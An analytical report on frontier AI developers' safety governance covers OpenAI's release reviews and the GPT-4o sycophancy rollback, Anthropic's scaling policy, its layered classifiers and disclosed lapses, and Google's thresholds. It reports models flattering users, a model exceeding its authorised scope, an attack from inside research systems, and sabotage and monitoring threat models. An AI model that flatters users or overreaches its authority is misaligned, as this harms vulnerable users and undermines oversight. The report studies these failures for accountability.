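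The public accounts also don't show who made the decision. Perhaps the SAG recommended against release and leadership agreed, in which case the credit belongs to the formal process that OpenAI already had. Or perhaps Glaese's own researchers decided that the model wasn't ready and it never reached the SAG, which is how Chen's version of the system should work at its best. Only in that case does the merger deserve the credit. One small clue is that OpenAI caught the fault after it had trained the model and planned a launch date, which is late given Chen's promise that safety staff would have influence early. However, GPT-6.1 Astra was probably well under way before July.

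While OpenAI was spreading responsibility for assessing risk across subject leads, it was also centralising the power to stop an experiment. Under the August rules, a serious alarm went to the safety, security and research teams together. If they could not show within 30 minutes that it was false, they were "expected to pause the activity". With three teams on call, each could wait for another to act. By November OpenAI had a system called Control Room, which can cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, according to ITHome. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works whether or not the researchers in charge of the job have added their own shutdown mechanism, but someone still has to recognise the danger and give the instruction.

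## OpenAI release reviews that missed a problem or were bypassed

About a year and a half before OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, it released an update to GPT-4o, the default ChatGPT model for most users. The update had made some of OpenAI's testers uneasy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

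OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and didn't mention the testers. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and describes the review stage by stage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later described what happened inside the company in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

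### How the update went wrong

OpenAI makes such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers. Some signals reward correctness, some safety, and some adherence to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, which discourage sycophancy. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them.

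The update also included other changes, including changes to the model's memory and the use of fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose that the reward signals together score a candid answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and that three changes each cut this lead by 0.08. Anyone who tests one change alone will find the candid answer still ahead, by 0.12. With all three in place, the lead is

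0.20 − 3 × 0.08 = −0.04,

so training now favours flattery. (These numbers are invented.) The obvious precaution is to test the combined model as well as the parts. OpenAI did that, but it had no test for sycophancy.

### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI put the combined model through several kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
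| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test | Thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers, patterns of use | Users preferred the new version and were more likely to return daily |
| Spot checks | Experts' impressions after long use | Slightly "off" |

In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and measured how they reacted. The test was not an independent check on the training because it used much the same evidence. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up data and then counted thumbs-up again in the test. This created a common-cause failure, because if people like flattery, it will raise both numbers, so a sycophantic model was almost bound to do well.

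The spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", didn't have this weakness. They were run by the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a member of the team said that the new version, known internally as HH, felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem among themselves but never wrote the word in a formal assessment. If the testers had only a vague feeling, OpenAI's main mistake was to lack a test for sycophancy,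 whereas if they had named the problem, it was to overrule them.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's subjective impressions justified withholding a model with good scores, and it chose to launch the model. Neither account names who made the decision. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and that the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for him and his product team. Turley was therefore judging success partly by a measure that the update improved.

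Willison (2025), who writes a blog on AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI came to much the same view and called the launch "the wrong call". Whether the decision was unreasonable at the time is harder to judge, because OpenAI's accounts don't give the testers' track record. Their unease about HH was strong evidence of a problem if they rarely complained, but very weak evidence if they had felt uneasy about most earlier updates and those had turned out fine.

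### Why there was no test for flattery

OpenAI had designed its release review mainly to address deliberate misuse. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, while staff used hallucination and deception evaluations more to track progress. Sycophancy is a different problem because the user means no harm and asks for nothing forbidden, and any single answer may look merely friendly. It also falls outside the Preparedness Framework.

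OpenAI also points out that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. That explains why the problem became more urgent, but it doesn't explain the missing test well, because people inside and outside OpenAI had noticed the danger long before. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and that Anthropic had an evaluation for it in 2022. In 2020, OpenAI's safety and policy researchers had looked into Replika, a chatbot companion app that used OpenAI's technology, and found that some users depended on their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

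OpenAI had even measured something close to the problem. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to chatbots more. But the finding was a good reason not to treat a rise in daily use as clear evidence of a better product.

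OpenAI researchers were already studying emotional reliance and mirroring, but the company had not yet made this work part of its release review. The staff who watched for trouble after release searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. In March, before HH, Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it.

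This counts against distributed safety work, at least in the form OpenAI had. Several teams each knew part of the answer, but none was responsible for identifying research findings that the review didn't yet test for.

### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

The most important promise in OpenAI's second account is to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. OpenAI said it would do this based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B test results look good. Under that rule, the testers' unease about HH could have been enough to stop its launch.

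OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the review, give spot checks more weight, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try models before launch "in some cases". The first post had focused more on fixing the product, through changes to training and a choice of personalities for users.

Withdrawing the update only partly fixed the problem, because it returned hundreds of millions of people to a version that was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI told users that this version, which dated from late March and was called GG inside the company, had "more balanced" behaviour. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost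 its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

GG may have been the more serious failure. Users noticed HH within hours because its flattery was absurd, whereas GG had been in use for about a month without a comparable outcry. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so most of these cases presumably involved other versions.

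Some evidence suggests that the product then improved. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared it with GPT-4o in October and found it better at detecting mental health problems. The Stanford lab's director, Nina Vasan, still found that it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. The MIT lab also found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated crises, but weaker when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

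A better model doesn't show that the new rule is working. Stronger evidence would be a case in which the metrics looked good, the testers objected, and OpenAI didn't launch. No such case involving flattery has become public. The closest is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But a model that exceeds its authorised scope is much more alarming to a developer than one that flatters users, and OpenAI found the problem in internal tests, so nobody had to object on intuition alone while the metrics looked good.

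Commercial pressure had also returned by October 2025, when Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. The next tester with a vague objection would therefore be holding up something the company badly wanted, although this pressure doesn't mean that OpenAI broke its promise.

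### GPT-4 in India

In an older episode, a review was reportedly skipped. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor and partner at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed frontier models. In its paper for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. They had also defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its deployment in other products. Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed.

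According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from its joint board with OpenAI, and Altman didn't tell OpenAI's directors. In winter 2022, he told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The article summarises an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who relied on insiders.

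Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance employee, had similarly said in June 2024 that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that Microsoft denied this at the time. Kokotajlo and Hagey's insiders were probably describing the same events, but they may have heard about them from the same colleagues, so the two reports don't count as fully independent evidence.

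In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). An expert on nonprofit governance hired by Musk's side testified that, assuming the lawyer's account was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified more generally that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman. The suit was about whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether anyone skipped a review.

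### A missed risk and a skipped review

OpenAI followed its review process for HH but still released a bad model, because the process did not test for sycophancy. In India, if the reports are right, the joint board never got to apply its process. A company that confuses these two failures will probably fix the wrong thing. Adding a sycophancy test would not have helped in India, where the whole review was reportedly skipped. HH would still have been released under a stricter sign-off rule, because the people in charge would have approved it.

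In the HH case, spot checks were an official stage of the review and did pick up the problem, so a missing measure only partly explains the failure. The process had no rule for what to do when a spot check went badly but everything else looked good, so the decision fell to people who had reasons to favour the quantitative results.

The case partly supports those who want safety judgement close to the work. The useful warning came from people who worked closely with the model every day, whereas a central unit that read only the scores would have seen a model that did well on almost everything. But Turley's product team was close to the model too, and it had its own reasons to launch. Knowing the model well helped only the staff whose job was to judge its behaviour, and they could not stop the launch. They needed authority, or at least a route to somebody who had authority and no stake in the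 daily numbers.

A central unit could instead have helped by noticing months earlier that OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance while the release review left it out. The unit would have needed permission to look for risks outside its official list, a task that few developers' frameworks assign to anyone. OpenAI already had a central body, the Safety Advisory Group, but its formal process covered catastrophic risks.

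Distributed teams would probably have done less about the India case. According to Kokotajlo, some employees suspected what had happened, but employees at one company can't easily stop a product team at another because of a suspicion. Distributed work offers some protection when a review is skipped, because refusals trained into a model remain whether or not anyone has approved it. But skipping the review removes the only point at which someone checks whether those refusals are good enough.

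The better defence against skipped reviews is a technical control that prevents staff from offering a model to users without a recorded approval. Without such a control, someone outside the product teams can regularly compare the models in use with the approvals on file. This is routine work for an internal auditor and requires no special knowledge of AI. The comparison would have found a model without an approval in India, but it would have found nothing missing for HH.

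## Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, risk reports and layered safeguards

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who then decide. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares in the decision. The officer is in charge of the company's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was the first frontier safety framework published by any company, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic also runs several technical safeguards in series, called its ASL-3 protections, which it built mainly to stop people from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons.

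### From a test to a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets thresholds for four dangers.

| Danger | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Replaces the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
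| Misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings | Has enough access, independence and skill at concealment that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress |

Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own, whereas OpenAI has two for them.

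Specialists inside Anthropic run the tests, assess each danger and draft a Risk Report. The report must describe the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.

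Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not at every launch. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier models. The rule on internal models is useful, since the attack on Hugging Face came from inside OpenAI's research systems. But that attack lasted about a weekend, so an analysis due within 30 days would have come after it ended.

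### Adviser and decision-maker

The officer both advises and decides. As an adviser, the officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, and checks that major contracts are consistent with it. As a decision-maker, the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and shares the "ultimate determination" on each Risk Report with the chief executive. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. The natural reading is that either can block a plan, because both must approve it. But an officer may find it hard to keep refusing a chief executive.

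This is more power than OpenAI's advisers have, but by Schuett's test for the three lines model, it also prevents the officer from being the independent check on a release. The same person interprets the rules, oversees their implementation and receives complaints about breaches.

The policy describes the officer only as "a designated member of staff" and doesn't require a separate reporting line. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. After the company's stock-market listing in November 2026, each of its seven co-founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Kaplan is not independent of the people who build and sell the models, although a founder may care about safety more than anyone else at the company and can contradict another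 founder when a hired risk manager might not dare to.

### What the board and the Trust see

After the two executives approve the Risk Report, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it with the internal feedback and the decision. The Trust consists of five people with no financial stake in its special share in the company. Its main power is to choose directors.

It is less clear how many directors the Trust controls. NPR reports that the Trust appoints four of the seven and that the founders effectively control the other three. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a news aggregator's account of the company's filing, reports that the Trust elects three directors directly and nominates a fourth. According to this account, the fourth can be appointed or removed only with the consent of a board committee that the founders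 are expected to control. The Trust would then be sure of only three seats, and the fourth, which could be decisive, would depend on the founders' agreement.

The Trust can also be dissolved if all seven co-founders agree and a majority of voting shareholders approve. HeadTopics reports that the founders hold 51% of the votes. If that figure applies to a vote on dissolution, the founders could meet both conditions by themselves. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over, for example, whether to delay a model for more tests. The need for all seven founders to agree is a real obstacle to dissolution, but the trustees would know it was possible before they started a dispute.

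The board and the Trust have to approve a Risk Report themselves only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already impose. A stronger check is sensible there, because a company can nearly always find a more careless rival. However, executives don't need anyone else's approval if they conclude that the risk is low in absolute terms, which gives them an incentive to reach that conclusion.

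Anthropic strengthened the Trust's position in April 2026. Trustees can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the reviewer, and receive regular briefings. These changes give trustees better information, but they still can't stop an ordinary release except through the directors they choose.

### Complaints from staff

Employees can report a suspected breach of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* anonymously or under their own names. In May 2025, under version 2.2, anonymous reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which was unsuitable for complaints about the officer. Staff can now choose among several recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic (2026) also added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which is useful for people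 who suspect a problem but aren't sure enough to accuse a colleague.

Anthropic promises to investigate each report, protect whoever files it from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. It doesn't promise to publish the number of reports, so outsiders can't tell whether staff use the process.

Employees also need enough information to raise concerns. Until July 2026, the policy entitled all staff with regular clearance to read the unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic now guarantees the full text to at least 200 people and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. NPR counts 5,300 employees, so the guaranteed minimum is under 4% of staff. Anthropic said that some facts important to the assessment are too sensitive for a fast-growing company to share widely. That is plausible, but a sceptical employee would most want to check those same facts.

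### The end of the pledge to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic pledged to temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with their abilities, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026.

Two conditional versions of the commitment to delay remain in an appendix. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Both conditions require knowledge of what rivals are doing in private, which Anthropic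 concedes it will often lack.

Version 3.0 replaced the old pledge with several duties. Anthropic must keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and grade its own progress. It calls these goals ambitious but "not hard commitments". Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports and outside review of them. The review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic also separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declined to promise the second part by itself.

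Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. PC Gamer reports that Kaplan told Time that "unilateral commitments" made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Whether this is right depends on how rivals respond to a pause. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful company poses one unit of risk a year and its rivals together pose six. If the careful company pauses and its rivals don't change, the total falls from seven to six. But if the rivals gain its customers and researchers, and this increases their risk by more than a sixth, the pause has made things worse. Anthropic does not estimate this effect in its policy. The calculation leaves out the chance that a pause by a leading company would alarm governments enough that they restrain all developers.

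The critics' reply is mostly about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that people relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes later agreements between companies and governments harder to reach. He credits Anthropic with saying openly and in advance that it wouldn't keep the promises. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who pressed for the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start. In a second post, he calls the new policy a plan of action and "not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.

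Anthropic's conduct since then offers some support for its side. Amodei wrote in October that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but held back general release until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks (his statement appears in full in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). By his account, Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by waiting. Nothing in the policy's four thresholds required the delay, because none of them concerns cyberattacks. OpenAI likewise held back GPT-6.1 Astra for a reason its thresholds didn't cover. Both decisions count against the view that only a binding pledge can stop a launch. But Anthropic decided for itself how long to wait, while it believed it was ahead, so the delay is weak evidence of what it would do when behind.

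Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. Among other things, Calvin complained that a second document, which Anthropic wrote to comply with the law, was weaker than the policy and had no binding provisions on models in internal use. If he is right, Anthropic has much the same problem with SB 53 as OpenAI. Amodei defended the compliance document and the changes in version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility.

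Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause even when no clause requires it, and version 3.2 gave the Trust its new powers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 narrowed access to unredacted reports and required the company to disclose every redaction in the public versions. These amendments had mixed effects on accountability, so the changes since February were not simply a retreat.

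### The layers behind ASL-3

Early versions of the policy set out ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required controls. Anthropic now uses the term only for protections it already has, because it found lists of controls for future models too rigid. It described its plans for the ASL-3 layers in October 2024, and one of its Risk Reports lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty for the models concerned.

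| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Training | Shapes the model's behaviour according to Anthropic's published constitution for Claude |
| Access rules | Give vetted users, such as safety testers, different safeguards from the public |
| Real-time classifiers | Smaller AI systems scan requests and answers as they appear, and can block them |
| Later monitoring | Slower systems examine conversations more closely and pass on suspicious ones |
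| Bug bounty and rapid response | Outsiders earn rewards for finding weaknesses, which staff then repair |
| Weight security | Keeps the trained model from being stolen, for example by requiring several people to authorise access |

Anthropic's policy doesn't assign each layer to a team. Going by the Roadmap's headings, which are a rough guide, alignment researchers are presumably responsible for training, safeguards staff for the classifiers and monitoring, and security staff for protecting the weights. Under the 2024 plan, an Executive Risk Council oversaw the security programmes. Anthropic wrote that the Roadmap's goals need collaboration, and sometimes sacrifices, from several parts of the company. The technical work is therefore distributed, although the decision on risk is made centrally.

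Anthropic also planned to update its real-time classifiers with findings from the monitoring and the bug bounty, so that weaknesses found in one layer would be fixed in another. This should lower each layer's miss rate, but it could also make a common-cause failure more likely, because every layer would be updated using the same known attacks and many of the layers are AI models from one developer.

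### Evidence on how well the layers work

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February, to build an internal method that could find flaws in the biological and chemical classifiers at least as well as all the bounty participants combined. In the clearest published test, Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it ran between April and September, using eight questions and three generations of classifier, for a total of 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 comparisons and matched it in the other. Anthropic (2026) reported the result in October, ahead of its deadline.

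This result is good for the defence because it helps to find flaws before attackers do. But it doesn't show what share of real attempts succeed, and Anthropic both ran and judged the contest. If the company comes to rely mainly on one automated system, any flaw that system can't detect will probably remain, so human participants are still useful even when they lose the contest.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. These cases show that the monitoring catches some misuse, but not how much it misses, since Anthropic can only report what it found.

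Amodei wrote that keeping missed threats very rare means the classifiers block a significant amount of harmless work, so much that biologists joke about it and competitors use it in their sales pitches. When Anthropic published *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an older model, Opus 5, and Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology. The company plans to give trusted researchers wider access. Its willingness to accept these restrictions in a profitable field is some evidence that it is sincere about the danger, but not that the classifiers work.

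### Claude Opus 4 and the missing definition

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, after tests suggested that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons. The process worked roughly as Anthropic had designed it, and an uncertain result led to stronger protection rather than a long argument about whether the model had definitely reached the capability threshold.

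The launch also drew attention to a promise that Anthropic had dropped. In 2023 the company had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy in force at the launch contained no such definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, and the company later added that it did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also included detailed warning-sign tests. Anthropic had written in March 2025 that it would no longer keep this commitment because, it said, dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. Only a reader who followed the policy's revisions closely would have known of the change.

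On 14 May, shortly before the launch, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard for its new model so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could do so, and that misuse by large numbers of ordinary users was the more likely danger. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it well before the launch.

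### Lapses that Anthropic disclosed

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the specified autonomy tests without updating the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one field had not been designed to show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had added much risk.

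That is probably true, and few companies publish such lists. In three of the four cases, Anthropic resolved the problem at least partly by changing the rule. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because rushed tests had been worse. A company might make such changes because it had learned from experience or because it found its rules inconvenient. Someone outside the team that broke the rule needs to judge which is the case.

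The Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed a much larger lapse. Anthropic had left its biological-weapons classifiers switched off for eleven months in 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and that it retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no more than "low". If the classifiers date from the launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the eleven months must have included February 2026, when Anthropic issued its first Risk Report. Its executives would then have approved that report while one of their main safeguards was switched off for some of the company's traffic.

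The danger may have been small, because contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers and the model still had its safety training. But in the earlier example of three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of attempts, switching off one raises the share that succeed from 0.1% to 1%. Testing the classifiers would not have revealed the gap, because they worked properly. Someone had to compare the places where people used Claude with the places where the classifiers were running. Anthropic was slow to detect other problems too. The earliest of its evaluation breaches in 2026 went unnoticed for about three months, according to the Office of Rep. Casar.

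Anthropic does deserve credit for the disclosure. Its policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, and this requirement led it to disclose an embarrassing fact. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the August report, thezvi (2026) wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of the reports at first, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it could have kept to itself.

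### What outside reviewers could see

METR, the research group that compared the frontier safety frameworks, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for this work but receives access to models from the companies. Its independence is good but not perfect, because it needs the companies to keep inviting it back.

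In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and other material with METR, which agreed with the conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The following spring, Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

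METR's reviewers were much harsher about the section on automated research in the first Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was very low, based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) found the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing doubtful, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The reviewers also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it. They would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but they accepted it because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that it had automated any key field. They reached the same verdict on a revised version in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

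So Anthropic's executives had approved a conclusion that was correct but inadequately supported. It is useful for an outsider to find this, because the same weak reasoning might give the wrong answer for the next model. But METR published the review in May, three months after the report. Even under the current policy, reviewers receive a report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism can improve the next decision more easily than the one they are reviewing.

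METR's most important review concerned the speed of Anthropic's research. Its staff worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-defined tasks (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. KSL reports that they also compared the public and private versions of the August Risk Report and judged that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration.

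Readers can't check much of this. Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The redactions in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four developers including Anthropic, had mostly left out nothing important to the conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the new redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He could well be right, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, with little means of testing either.

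The finding also bears on Anthropic's own threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI to progress at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. On Anthropic's index of test scores, METR put the acceleration at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (Read loosely as a range of probabilities, that gives a little under four chances in ten that the true figure is at least 2.)

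Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But METR itself cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase, and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic would need to compare recent progress with the fastest earlier period, not just the latest one.

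McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. The company has a strong interest in the answer, as OpenAI did when outsiders asked whether its model had reached the Critical level. If Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold, outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report will change from optional to mandatory, and the Trust will have to approve the reviewer.

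## Google and Microsoft, where AI safety review sits inside a large company

Anthropic wrote its first risk policy in 2023, when it was a young company that sold little besides access to its models. Google and Microsoft already had lawyers, security teams and launch procedures for hundreds of products when frontier models arrived, and they added the new risks to their existing review processes. Many people at either company can therefore catch a problem, but outsiders have more trouble finding out which of them can stop a release.

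Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds the Gemini models. Other parts of Google put them into products such as the Chrome browser and Google Search, so Google reviews a model once in isolation and again in each product that uses it.

### Google's thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1 of a document that first appeared in May 2024. It sets five Critical Capability Levels, Google's name for its main capability thresholds. For each one, Google recommends how well a developer should protect the trained model from theft, using a scale devised by the research organisation RAND.

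| Danger | Critical Capability Level | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to do the same | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same result | 2+ |
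| Faster AI research | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| Automated AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

Level 2+ is Google's own addition to the scale, with extra protection against insiders and well-funded groups other than states.

These definitions are looser than those of Google's competitors. Unlike Google, OpenAI puts figures on severe harm. Anthropic's threshold for faster research is a doubling, which is why METR's staff could argue that Anthropic had crossed it. The same argument against Google would be weaker, because "substantially" has no agreed size.

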